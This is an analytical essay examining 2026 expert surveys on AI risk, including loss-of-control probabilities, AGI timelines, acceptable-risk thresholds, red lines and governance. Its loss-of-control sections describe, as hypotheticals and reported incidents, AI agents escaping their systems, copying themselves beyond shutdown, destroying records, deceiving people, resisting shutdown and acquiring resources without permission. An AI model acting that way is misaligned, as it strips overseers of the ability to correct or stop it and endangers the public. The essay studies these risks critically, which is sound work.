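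Better warning is the other main hope. Across IST's whole sample, 73 percent named intelligence analysis and early warning among the functions that could gain most from AI. The nuclear panel ranked AI errors as its top risk, but the two groups may be thinking of different kinds of warning. An AI system that notices fuel trucks and field hospitals near a border three weeks before an invasion gives analysts time to check its findings and diplomats time to act on them, and a false alarm wastes some work. When a system reports missiles in flight, a president has only a few minutes to respond, and a mistake could start a nuclear war.

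Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that most respondents saw preventing conflict as AI's main opportunity, while a vocal minority said the real advantage lies in American primacy. The minority may also see primacy as a way to keep the peace, since a much weaker China would have good reason to avoid a fight. But the danger of war is greatest while the gap is still opening, because Chinese leaders who expect to be much weaker in five years, and who think a war is likely anyway, would have a reason to fight it now.

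## Loss of control and global catastrophe

In the false-alarm scenario that worries IST's nuclear panel, AI misleads a human, but the human still gives the order. IST also asked about AI that people no longer control and about catastrophes far larger than anything AI has caused. CFR did not ask for probabilities of such events, so IST's answers can't be checked against those of a second group of foreign policy specialists.

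### From loss of control to extinction

IST asked about three outcomes of increasing severity, and the estimates drop steeply from one to the next.

| Outcome | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of respondents between 15% and 75%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5%; 26% gave at least 10% |
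| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | A majority gave less than 1% |

The 40 percent figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, and the others come from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Most respondents put the chance of the catastrophe below 10 percent, typically between 1 and 5 percent.

Suppose a respondent gives 33 percent for loss of control, 3 percent for the catastrophe and 0.5 percent for extinction. Suppose she also thinks that any catastrophe would have to begin with a loss of control in the next ten years. In her view, the chance that a loss of control leads to a catastrophe is then:

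3 / 33 ≈ 9 percent

She gives a loss of control a one in eleven chance of killing 10 million people by 2050. If she thinks AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways, such as by helping terrorists start a pandemic, that chance must be lower. By the same reasoning, she gives a loss of control at most a 1.5 percent chance of ending in extinction.

This respondent is hypothetical, but the published figures show a similar gap. Eighty-seven percent of respondents put the probability of loss of control at 10 percent or more, while only 26 percent put the probability of the catastrophe that high.

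The deadlines make the gap more surprising, because respondents gave the lowest probabilities for the longest period, which leaves the most time for something to go wrong. They also tended to expect AI far above human level in the late 2030s, just after the ten-year period for loss of control ends but well before the other two deadlines. If they thought losing control of AI usually leads to mass death, their estimates for the catastrophe should be much higher.

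So most of them probably understood "outside human control" to include events that people could survive and often reverse. An AI agent that escapes its assigned system, runs for two days and then gets shut down would count. A government that gradually hands so many decisions to AI that no official can explain or change them might also count.

The format of the questions may account for part of the drop, though it seems unlikely to account for all of it. Respondents appear to have typed a number for loss of control and chosen from ranges for the other two. People with little idea of the answer often type 50, whereas a list of ranges that starts below 1 percent makes very small answers seem normal.

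### What "outside human control" could mean

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published a few months before the survey, shares two of its authors. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. Gruetzemacher (2026), who writes about how to respond to loss of control, uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which the system is outside anyone's control.

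A US Senate bill from September 2025 defines a loss-of-control scenario much more loosely. According to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly's summary, the definition includes an AI system that acts against human instructions or beyond its intended scope. Three hypothetical events show how much the choice of definition matters.

| Event | Senate bill | IST, February 2026 | International AI Safety Report |
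|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's AI agent grants refunds that its instructions forbid, and the manager switches it off | Yes | No | No |
| A company's AI agent destroys the only copy of its records before staff stop it | Yes | Arguably | No |
| An AI system copies itself to servers in many countries, and nobody can shut it down | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two officials who agree about everything AI is likely to do could still answer 99 percent and 5 percent, if the first is thinking of the refunds and the second of the worldwide copies. IST's respondents clustered towards both ends of the scale. Either different readings of the question or real disagreement about AI would produce that pattern, and the published figures aren't enough to tell them apart. IST could find out in a future survey by asking about specific events like those in the table.

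IST had reason to expect some confusion about loss of control. In their February paper, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that members of an IST working group thought policymakers lacked a general awareness of what it is. IST then ran two crisis exercises, which confirmed this. Most of the survey's respondents had worked on AI policy and had probably seen the term before, but they may have seen it defined differently.

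The press release makes the event sound more serious. It says the question was about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", words that don't appear in the full report's account of the result. If respondents saw those words, the refunds would no longer count, and a median of 33 percent would be far more alarming. But respondents would then also have to believe that permanently uncontrollable AI would probably kill fewer than 10 million people.

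Several respondents described loss of control as a slow erosion of human oversight, and one worried about "what human skills atrophied" as people handed their work to AI. If banks, hospitals and power companies all came to depend on AI that their staff no longer understood, people might permanently lose control without anyone dying. Staff at the Institute for Security and Technology also expect a gradual process. In their *Q&A* (2026), they borrow Hemingway's line about how a man goes bankrupt, gradually and then suddenly.

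### How confident the respondents were

Half the respondents put the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent or lower, so at least half thought AI would more likely than not stay under control. This contradicts the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, whom Mauro quotes as saying at the launch event that respondents are "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". Respondents largely agreed that the chance is at least 10 percent, but being sure that a danger is real is different from being sure that it will happen.

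The median respondent gave a 33 percent probability that AI would escape human control within ten years. The press release misreports this as 33 percent of respondents expecting it to happen, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues repeat the error in their online summary. The other published figures suggest that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought it more likely than not, since a quarter answered 75 percent or more and at most half answered more than 33 percent. The share who expected it may therefore happen to be close to 33 percent.

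The median is also sensitive to who responded, because so few answers lie near the middle. If 56 people answered 20 percent and 55 answered 75 percent, the median would be 20 percent, but moving one person from the lower group to the higher one would raise it to 75. IST's answers are more spread out, so its median is more stable, but replacing a handful of respondents could still have moved it a long way. The range from 15 to 75 percent summarizes the group's views better than the median of 33 percent.

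The July 2026 incidents, in which AI agents being tested reached real systems, became public after both 2026 surveys had closed. Tkeshelashvili says in the press release that she is sure they would have influenced the results. The incidents would probably have raised the estimates for loss of control more than those for catastrophe, since the AI agents got past their limits but nobody died.

### Whether operators could regain control

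IST asked its cyber panel how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident. Forty-eight percent said it "depends entirely on implementation", 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent either lacked confidence or suspected that operators might have no way to regain it.

These shares add up to 102 percent, possibly because of rounding. For example, if 40 of the panel's 42 members answered and split 19, 11, 5 and 5 across four options, every share would round up and the total would be 102. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attribute the result to "respondents" in their discussion of the key findings, so readers could easily mistake it for the view of all 111.

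They take it as a lack of confidence, and no one was highly confident, which supports that reading. But the largest group gave a conditional answer, which is reasonable because the question didn't specify a system. A company can cut off an agent that runs on the company's own servers and uses a password that expires every hour. It will have much more trouble cutting off one that can rent computers elsewhere and create new accounts. Specialists who expect most companies to build the first kind will be less worried than those who expect the second. It would have been more useful to ask them which kind they expect.

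### When respondents expect human-level AI

IST asked for forecasts of what it calls AGI-like systems, which have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and ASI-like systems, which significantly surpass humans in all domains. The median best guess was 2032 for AGI-like systems and 2038 for the step from AGI-like to ASI-like systems.

The best guess for when AGI-like systems will arrive was 2032 or earlier for 63 percent of respondents and 2035 or earlier for 80 percent. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that 80 percent expect such systems by 2035, they mean that 80 percent think the chance by then is at least one in two. Many of those respondents may also see a substantial chance that it takes much longer.

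The press release also reports that the median respondent was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive by 2040. Because this is a median, about half the group gave 2040 or, in some cases, a later year for that level of confidence. The figure also excludes the 17 people who gave their years in an inconsistent order.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report a median gap of five years between the two kinds of system, although 2032 and 2038 are six years apart. Both figures can be right, because the median of the gaps need not equal the gap between the medians:

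| Respondent | AGI-like | ASI-like | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| B | 2032 | 2038 | 6 years |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Median | 2032 | 2038 | 5 years |

Twenty respondents, or 18 percent of the sample, said the transition to ASI-like systems would never happen. If IST calculated the 2038 median only from people who named a year, the median for the whole sample would be later. Eighty-one percent expected the transition within ten years of AGI. If that percentage is also of the full sample, almost nobody expected a slower transition, such as AI reaching human level and then improving slowly for thirty years.

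Several respondents said their timelines had shortened in recent months. IST collected answers over eleven weeks, during which companies released new models, so two people with the same outlook might have named different years if one answered in early May and the other in July.

### Whether anyone would see it coming

Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and 39 percent were sceptical. Only 5 percent were very confident.

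Shanahan and Reiner write in their foreword that the community can't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. That goes beyond the survey question, which, as the report describes it, was about signs that human-level AI is near. A respondent could expect plenty of notice that such a system is coming, since companies like to announce their progress, and still fear that it would slip out of control without warning. A respondent could also expect little notice of the system's arrival but think that a loss of control would be visible in time.

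RAND, a US research organisation that works closely with government, reports in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that specialists have no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would best warn of it.

In their February paper for IST, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a system that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks, so that it can be used to watch for loss of control of AI. They list seven indicators, including deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and define warning levels from zero to five. At level one, the behaviour appears only in research. At level three, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level five, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread.

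By their account, all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is also why someone might doubt that warnings will be reliable. Analysts learn a lot when an army moves blood supplies to a border, because armies rarely do it unless they expect casualties. But if AI models have been deceiving testers for years without disaster, analysts can learn little from another case about whether a disaster is one year away or twenty. The warning levels are meant to help by tracking how common and how serious the behaviour becomes. But telling level three from level four will require judgement, and the people making that judgement may be under pressure to keep a profitable product running.

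Respondents who did expect warnings worried that nobody would know what to do with them. One wrote that there would be signals, but questioned whether people were prepared for the larger event. Others pointed out that no legal framework or agreed threshold exists for turning a warning into a decision.

### Those who reject the idea of AGI

In the optional comments, a minority of respondents objected to the questions themselves. Several said that AGI and ASI were not useful concepts for policy, and one argued that the military can use AI well without taking a view on whether AGI is coming. Some suspected a commercial motive behind the term, because a company can define AGI in whatever way helps it raise money.

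They have a point about the definition. An AI system could be far better than any human at finding software flaws and still be poor at running a warehouse. Such a system wouldn't count as AGI-like under IST's definition, which requires human-level ability in all domains, but defence officials would still need to worry about it. Officials therefore can't infer much from a 2032 forecast for AGI about when particular dangers will arrive, and some could arrive well before then.

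These sceptics can doubt superintelligence and still worry about other AI risks, such as automation bias. One respondent thought that others were vastly overestimating the returns from current AI and vastly underestimating its risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the sceptics a vocal minority but don't report how many there were or how they answered the numerical questions. Some may have entered "never" for ASI, and others may have left the years blank.

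### Who is above their own limit

Arthur Compton, a physicist on the US atomic bomb project, inspired IST's survey. In 1942 he had to estimate the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether the work should go ahead. Shanahan and Reiner write that they wanted a "Compton Constant" for AI, a measure of how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control of advanced AI against its benefits.

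IST therefore asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. Thirty-five percent of respondents put the limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent put it at 5 percent or higher. Another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to set one.

About 13 people in the second group would accept a 20 percent or greater chance of catastrophe. Since the catastrophe kills at least 10 million people, they would accept an expected death toll of at least two million. They may believe that the alternative, in which China leads, is more dangerous. In February, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly had argued that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. About a quarter of the respondents would accept at least that much risk of catastrophe in exchange for leadership.

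IST then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the actual risk, and this produced the survey's most striking headline, that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they themselves find acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. Converting the published percentages back into people gives:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
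|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both questions | 55 | | 50% |

So 34 people, or 31 percent of the sample, stand behind the headline.

Even among the 56, the majority depends on the nine people whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. Someone who chose 1 to 5 percent for both could see a 2 percent risk and accept 4 percent, which would put the risk below their limit. Without those nine, the share falls to 45 percent.

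The bottom of the scale causes a bigger problem. "Below 1 percent" seems to have been the lowest range for both questions. Anyone who chose it as their limit could not estimate the risk in a lower range, so IST would count them as at or above their limit however small they thought the risk was. An official who would accept a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe and thinks the real chance is 0.1 percent would be among the 61 percent. An official who would accept a 25 percent chance and thinks the real chance is 15 percent would be among the 39 percent, despite considering a catastrophe 150 times as likely.

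A rough estimate shows how much this could matter. Of the 76 percent of respondents who did not say they were too uncertain, nearly half put their limit below 1 percent. If the same was true of the 56:

35 / 76 ≈ 46 percent

0.46 × 56 ≈ 26 people

On these assumptions, about 26 of the 34 people behind the 61 percent figure would have counted automatically. Of the 30 people with higher limits, eight put the risk at or above their limit and 22 put it below. The 61 percent would then mostly reflect how little risk people are willing to accept, and only to a small extent how much risk they see.

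The exact wording of the question could change this reading. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it in their main text as asking for the most risk society should accept, but in a chart caption as asking which probabilities would make it unacceptable to pursue AI leadership. If respondents saw the second version, those who chose "below 1 percent" meant that even a risk that small was unacceptable, and IST would be right to count them all.

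### The half who are missing

If everyone answered the question about limits, about 27 of the 55 missing people said they were too uncertain to set one, and the other 28 or so must have given no concrete estimate of the risk. The share of all respondents who put the risk at or above their limit could be anywhere from 31 percent, if none of the 55 would do so, to 80 percent, if all of them would.

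People who decline to set a limit may well differ from those who set one, and from each other. Some may doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and think that a precise limit would only look scientific. Some may be so worried that they find it offensive to trade any number of deaths for American leadership in AI. Others may think that the decision isn't theirs to make. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have yet to agree on a tolerable level of risk from AI, and that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable calls for democratic deliberation. A career official used to carrying out the decisions of elected leaders might agree.

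The doubters would probably lower the 61 percent and the offended would probably raise it, while the official could move it either way. We don't know how many there are of each, so we can't tell which way the missing answers would move the result. For many of these people, the comparison doesn't make sense because they have no limit to be above.

Some of IST's own accounts treat this more carefully than others. The executive summary and the online summary explain that the 61 percent refers to people who answered both questions, but the press release leaves that out. Shanahan and Reiner attribute the finding to a majority of respondents and say it is based on conversations with over 100 experts, about twice the number who answered both questions. Elsewhere the report claims that most respondents think the risk "right now" exceeds their threshold, and a chart heading also puts most experts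 above their threshold. Only 45 percent of the 56 gave a risk estimate above their threshold, and the estimates were for a catastrophe by 2050.

At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said the finding was about humans losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe. But according to the report, the question covered any AI-caused catastrophe, so a respondent who mainly fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could also have given a high number.

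A fairer headline would be that about three in ten respondents put the risk at or above what they would accept, two in ten put it below, and half did not give answers that IST could compare. This is less dramatic but still worrying, because at least 25 people with national security experience think the chance of a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths is higher than society should accept.

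Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that experts are deeply split on acceptable risk, and that it may be more urgent to ask which specific actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. This is a sensible response to the data, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent can agree, without settling that difference, that AI should never launch a nuclear weapon.

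Rules about what AI may do work less well for loss of control, because they are only useful while people can still make AI follow them. The rules that would help most apply earlier, to what companies build, how they test it and what they connect it to. Those rules could slow AI development, so people would again have to decide how much risk to accept in return for speed.

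## Weak governance, and the safeguards respondents want

Rules on what companies may build only work if a government can write and enforce them. Rankings of AI hazards often leave out the danger that governments will fail to do so, perhaps because weak rules don't directly cause deaths. CFR's survey was largely about that danger, and IST asked practitioners which safeguards they wanted.

### Few expect common rules by 2035

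More than 80 percent of CFR's respondents gave international AI governance in 2035 a coherence score below 50 out of 100, and 52 percent gave it a score below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29. This was the closest thing to a consensus that Brandt and Segal found.

The top of the scale, though, required all major countries to follow common, enforced rules. Even the rules on nuclear weapons would fall short of that, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main treaty. Someone who answered 29 may still expect several useful agreements on AI. CFR also asked how likely a binding treaty with real verification is by 2035, which would be easier to interpret, but Brandt and Segal don't give the result in their text.

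Respondents were more pessimistic about national institutions. Only 5 percent, or about 12 people, thought that regulators, courts and similar bodies would keep pace with AI. Brandt and Segal present this in their full results as a judgement about today, but CFR asked about 2035. The other 95 percent did not all expect institutions to lag, because respondents could choose a neutral answer. CFR also asked about all countries at once, so a respondent who trusted regulators in Brussels but not in Washington had to give one answer for both.

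Brandt and Segal list job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture (companies gaining influence over the officials who oversee them) as the top concerns about this lag. CFR named only four possible concerns, and the one missing from their list is that courts cannot handle harms caused by AI.

CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* accepts fragmented rules and argues that the governance that matters will emerge where banks, hospitals and city governments use AI. This is persuasive for a program that decides who gets a loan, because if France and Brazil regulate it differently, each country mostly lives with the results of its own rules. It is much less persuasive for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because lax rules in one country would endanger all the others.

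### Who will build frontier AI, and who gains power

CFR's respondents disagreed far more about how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected two or three, and 54 percent expected dozens. Most moved the slider well towards one end, and only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60, so an average would represent very few of them.

Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, attribute the split to two views of the technology. Only a few actors will be able to afford better AI if it keeps requiring bigger models, more data and more computing power, but many will if new algorithms or chips make frontier models small and cheap.

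Brandt and Segal acknowledge in the full results that some of the disagreement may be about words, because CFR didn't say whether an "actor" was a country or a company. Someone who counts countries might see two at the frontier today, the United States and China, while someone who counts companies would see OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several others. Two respondents with the same expectations for 2035 could therefore put the slider at opposite ends.

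Younger respondents were more likely to expect concentration, but age explains only part of the split, and both views were common in every age group. Guessing "dozens" for every respondent would be right 54 percent of the time, while guessing each age group's majority view would be right about 62 percent of the time.

The number of builders affects how governments could regulate them. Inspectors can visit three companies more easily than fifty, but each of the three would have more power to resist. Since fewer than 20 percent of respondents expect coherent governance, at least 26 percent must expect a few builders with no common rules, and at least 34 percent must expect many builders with no common rules.

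Seventy-five percent of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70 percent thought frontier AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most. The other options were armed groups, criminal networks and civil society. Brandt and Segal summarize this as a prediction that labs will be the most powerful non-state actors. That is a slightly different claim, because an actor can gain the most leverage without becoming the most powerful.

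They point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit in June 2026. That shows the companies' access to governments more than their leverage over them. Better evidence of leverage would be a government dropping a rule because a company objected to it. States also keep powers that companies lack, such as the power to take over a leading AI lab, which was one of the events CFR asked about.

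IST's practitioners often complained that the government has too few people who can check companies' claims. This shortage could also give companies influence, and one practitioner warned that they could then "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". Respondents also pointed to institutional weaknesses when IST asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats: 59 percent chose speed of response, 48 percent legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent coordination between government and companies.

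### Whether an accident would bring better rules

CFR listed several events and asked how each would change the outlook if it happened within three years.

| Event | Who can build frontier AI | International governance |
|---|---|---|
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect fewer actors | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect fewer actors | Over 70% expect more coherence, 9% little effect |
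| State takeover of a leading lab | Over 60% expect fewer actors | No figure in the text |
| Open-source model that matches the frontier | Over 65% expect more actors | No figure in the text |
| Shared computing among Global South states | Over 65% expect more actors | No figure in the text |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expect little effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |

Respondents unsurprisingly think a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. It is more informative that most of them think a serious accident, if one happened, would push countries towards common rules. Brandt and Segal overstate this result when they write that more than 70 percent consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents rated each event separately and never chose the most likely trigger, and CFR didn't ask how likely an accident was.

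The AI incidents of summer 2026 offer an early, imperfect test. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that a September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for a line of communication about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the leaders also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. It quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, who called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

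If American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, a hotline could help Washington convince Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But a hotline would fall far short of common rules with enforcement. It does fit what CFR's respondents expected, since a plurality thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding global framework. A deadlier accident might push the two countries to agree on more than a hotline, or it might lead them to blame each other.

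### Which uses of AI respondents would prohibit

IST asked which red lines respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not autonomously control NC3 | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
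| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Only four or five people did not choose the rule on nuclear use. The majorities at the bottom of the table are much less certain, because even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine points. The 56 percent is lower than one might expect, given that lethal systems acting without human authorization ranked second among respondents' military concerns. Some respondents may worry about such weapons but want to keep them for defence, such as on a ship with seconds to shoot down a dozen missiles.

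The two least popular red lines, on autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance, are also the ones still in dispute. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over them in early 2026. Members of Congress then introduced several bills to write Anthropic's restrictions into law. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The ban covers a use of AI that practitioners already agree should be off limits, and the survey is less useful for the harder cases.

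### Treaties and testing

Sixty-one percent of IST's respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Ten percent opposed this and 17 percent were uncertain. Another 14 people chose "other", and most of them gave conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, while others wanted non-binding norms first.

Yet when IST asked what would reduce catastrophic AI risk, international coordination came last, with 44 percent rating it effective. If everyone answered both questions, at least 17 percent of respondents want arms control but don't rate international coordination as effective. They may think a treaty is worth trying even if it will probably fail, or that it could limit weapons without preventing other catastrophes.

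IST's nuclear panel preferred modest steps. Seventy-two percent supported confidence-building measures, such as telling other countries how AI fits into nuclear command, and 62 percent wanted arms control to include red lines on specific uses. Only 26 percent favoured relying on informal norms alone. The panel's support for red lines was far below the 96 percent in the main survey, possibly because a treaty ban is harder to verify than a national rule.

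IST's respondents also worried about the lack of international norms for military AI. More than a third rated it extremely concerning, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that no respondent gave that rating to any other diplomatic or geopolitical risk. That is odd, since several of the other risks also caused considerable concern. An error in the form or the data could explain it, so the exact contrast needs checking before anyone relies on it.

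Testing and evaluating models was the most trusted safeguard, but the IST report gives two figures for the share of respondents who rated it effective. The figure is 79 percent in the summary of the policy section and 74 percent in the detailed finding. Technical safeguards also have two figures, 74 percent in one place and 69 percent in the other. The report does not explain either difference.

One possible explanation is that the summary leaves out people who answered "unsure". If 6 percent were unsure about testing and 7 percent about technical safeguards, the higher figures follow:

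74 / 0.94 ≈ 79 percent

69 / 0.93 ≈ 74 percent

IST could easily confirm whether the summary's percentages exclude respondents who were unsure. Testing comes first either way, but excluding them matters more for operational governance, about which 12 percent were unsure. The summary gives it 71 percent, which would be about 62 percent of everyone who answered if the unsure were excluded.

A larger problem is that respondents put the most faith in a safeguard that many say the government cannot carry out independently. Testing itself can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

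The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) says in its press release that 93 percent favoured mandatory rules on AI cyber risks. According to the full report, 93 percent of the 42 cyber panelists wanted some form of standard: 36 percent preferred federal baselines combined with rules for each sector, 31 percent preferred sector standards alone, and 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Only the last option was explicitly mandatory as the report describes it, though some panelists who chose the other two may also want binding rules. Cybersecurity Dive reports the same split as if it covered all of IST's respondents.

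Eighty-five percent of the panel wanted oversight before AI systems reach advanced cyber capabilities. But almost all panelists thought AI agents could already find software flaws on their own. If they counted that as an advanced cyber capability, the oversight they want is already late.

### Speed against safety

IST asked respondents to choose between faster AI development and more attention to safety. Thirty-eight percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. In their foreword, Shanahan and Reiner describe this as a tilt towards caution, but only about three more people leaned towards safety than towards speed.

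The strong opinions lean more clearly one way, with 12 percent strongly for safety and 2 percent strongly for speed. Scoring a strong preference as two points, a mild one as one and "balanced" as zero gives:

(2 × 12 + 20 − 27 − 2 × 2) / 100 = 0.13

On a scale from −2 (speed) to +2 (safety), the average respondent leaned only slightly toward safety. The sample probably overrepresents people who take AI risk seriously, and that alone could explain so small a lean.

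Respondents were more cautious about the kind of AI to build. Only 10 percent would prioritise general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. Twenty-eight percent preferred general systems with little autonomy, another 28 percent preferred highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and 22 percent preferred narrow systems with little autonomy. People had to pick one priority, so those who chose another option did not necessarily want to ban general, autonomous AI. Many of them nonetheless expect human-level AI by the early 2030s.

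Those who want to move faster argue that delay is dangerous too. One respondent complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk", which limits innovation. Others blamed slow procurement and a culture that tolerates almost no failure. If attackers already move faster than defenders can respond, a government leaves its networks exposed while it spends three years approving a defensive tool. Another respondent argued that the military that learns fastest will win even if its AI is slightly worse, and armies learn by trying things that sometimes fail.

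Competition with China strengthens this case. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models is about three points, down from 17 in 2023. With a lead that small, a pause by one country could let the other overtake it. Respondents who disagree would rather put resources into arms control, even if that means giving up some capability.

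However, much of the case for speed is about how quickly the government adopts AI, while IST's question was about how quickly AI develops. An official could, without contradiction, want the Pentagon to buy software in three months instead of three years and want companies to spend longer testing their most powerful models. The argument about learning from failure also works only when failures do little harm, as with a program that schedules aircraft repairs, where a mistake grounds a plane for a day. It doesn't work for a program that warns of a nuclear attack.

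## What machine learning researchers answer

Researchers who publish on AI disagree about its pace as much as IST's practitioners do. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked them which global speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower pace and 29 percent the current pace.

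AI Impacts published these answers in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 21 months after the respondents gave them. The respondents answered before they had seen the models of 2025 and 2026 or heard of the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Who answered

AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10 percent, according to Portfolio. It then removed 472 people whom it had invited by mistake. The response rate in the 2023 round was 15 percent. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

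Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recently published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Smartmania covered in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. But Palisade found these people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews don't show how many people inside the companies hold such views.

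AI Impacts' sample could also overrepresent worried people. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presented the 2023 results, argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something comparable. Suppose that only 34 percent of all researchers hold that view, but that 14 percent of them respond to surveys like this one, compared with 7 percent of their colleagues. The share among respondents would then be:

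(0.34 × 14) / (0.34 × 14 + 0.66 × 7) ≈ 51 percent

So a narrow majority of respondents could come from a third of the profession, if worried researchers were twice as likely to respond.

Researchers worried about AI risk probably weren't twice as likely to respond as others. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that the invitations obscured the topic. Researchers who didn't know the survey covered extinction couldn't have ignored it for that reason. She also paid respondents and sent many reminders, which should have brought in people with little interest in AI risk. Some may have guessed the topic, since the series has run since 2016 and attracts a lot of press coverage, but that seems unlikely to account for a twofold difference.

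For the 2023 round, AI Impacts also looked up the demographic details of many people who had not responded, to check whether respondents resembled them. Like TRIP's checks, this comparison can't show whether the two groups hold different opinions.

Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, but it is hard to guess whether they would also rate the danger lower.

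People who choose a survey for its topic may give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the extinction question to people at an event on that subject. Their median answer before the event was about 50 percent, while the researchers' median in 2023 was 5 percent. The two surveys differed in other ways too, but a gap that wide suggests that obscuring the topic was worthwhile.

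People who quit early had little effect on the results. Ninety-five percent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, compared with two-thirds of CFR's respondents. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still have been 5 percent if everyone who left early or skipped an extinction question had been less worried than everyone who answered.

### When they expect machines to outperform people

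AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which researchers gave it a 50 percent chance of existing has become earlier with each survey.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

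Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date became 12 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two, which may be why.

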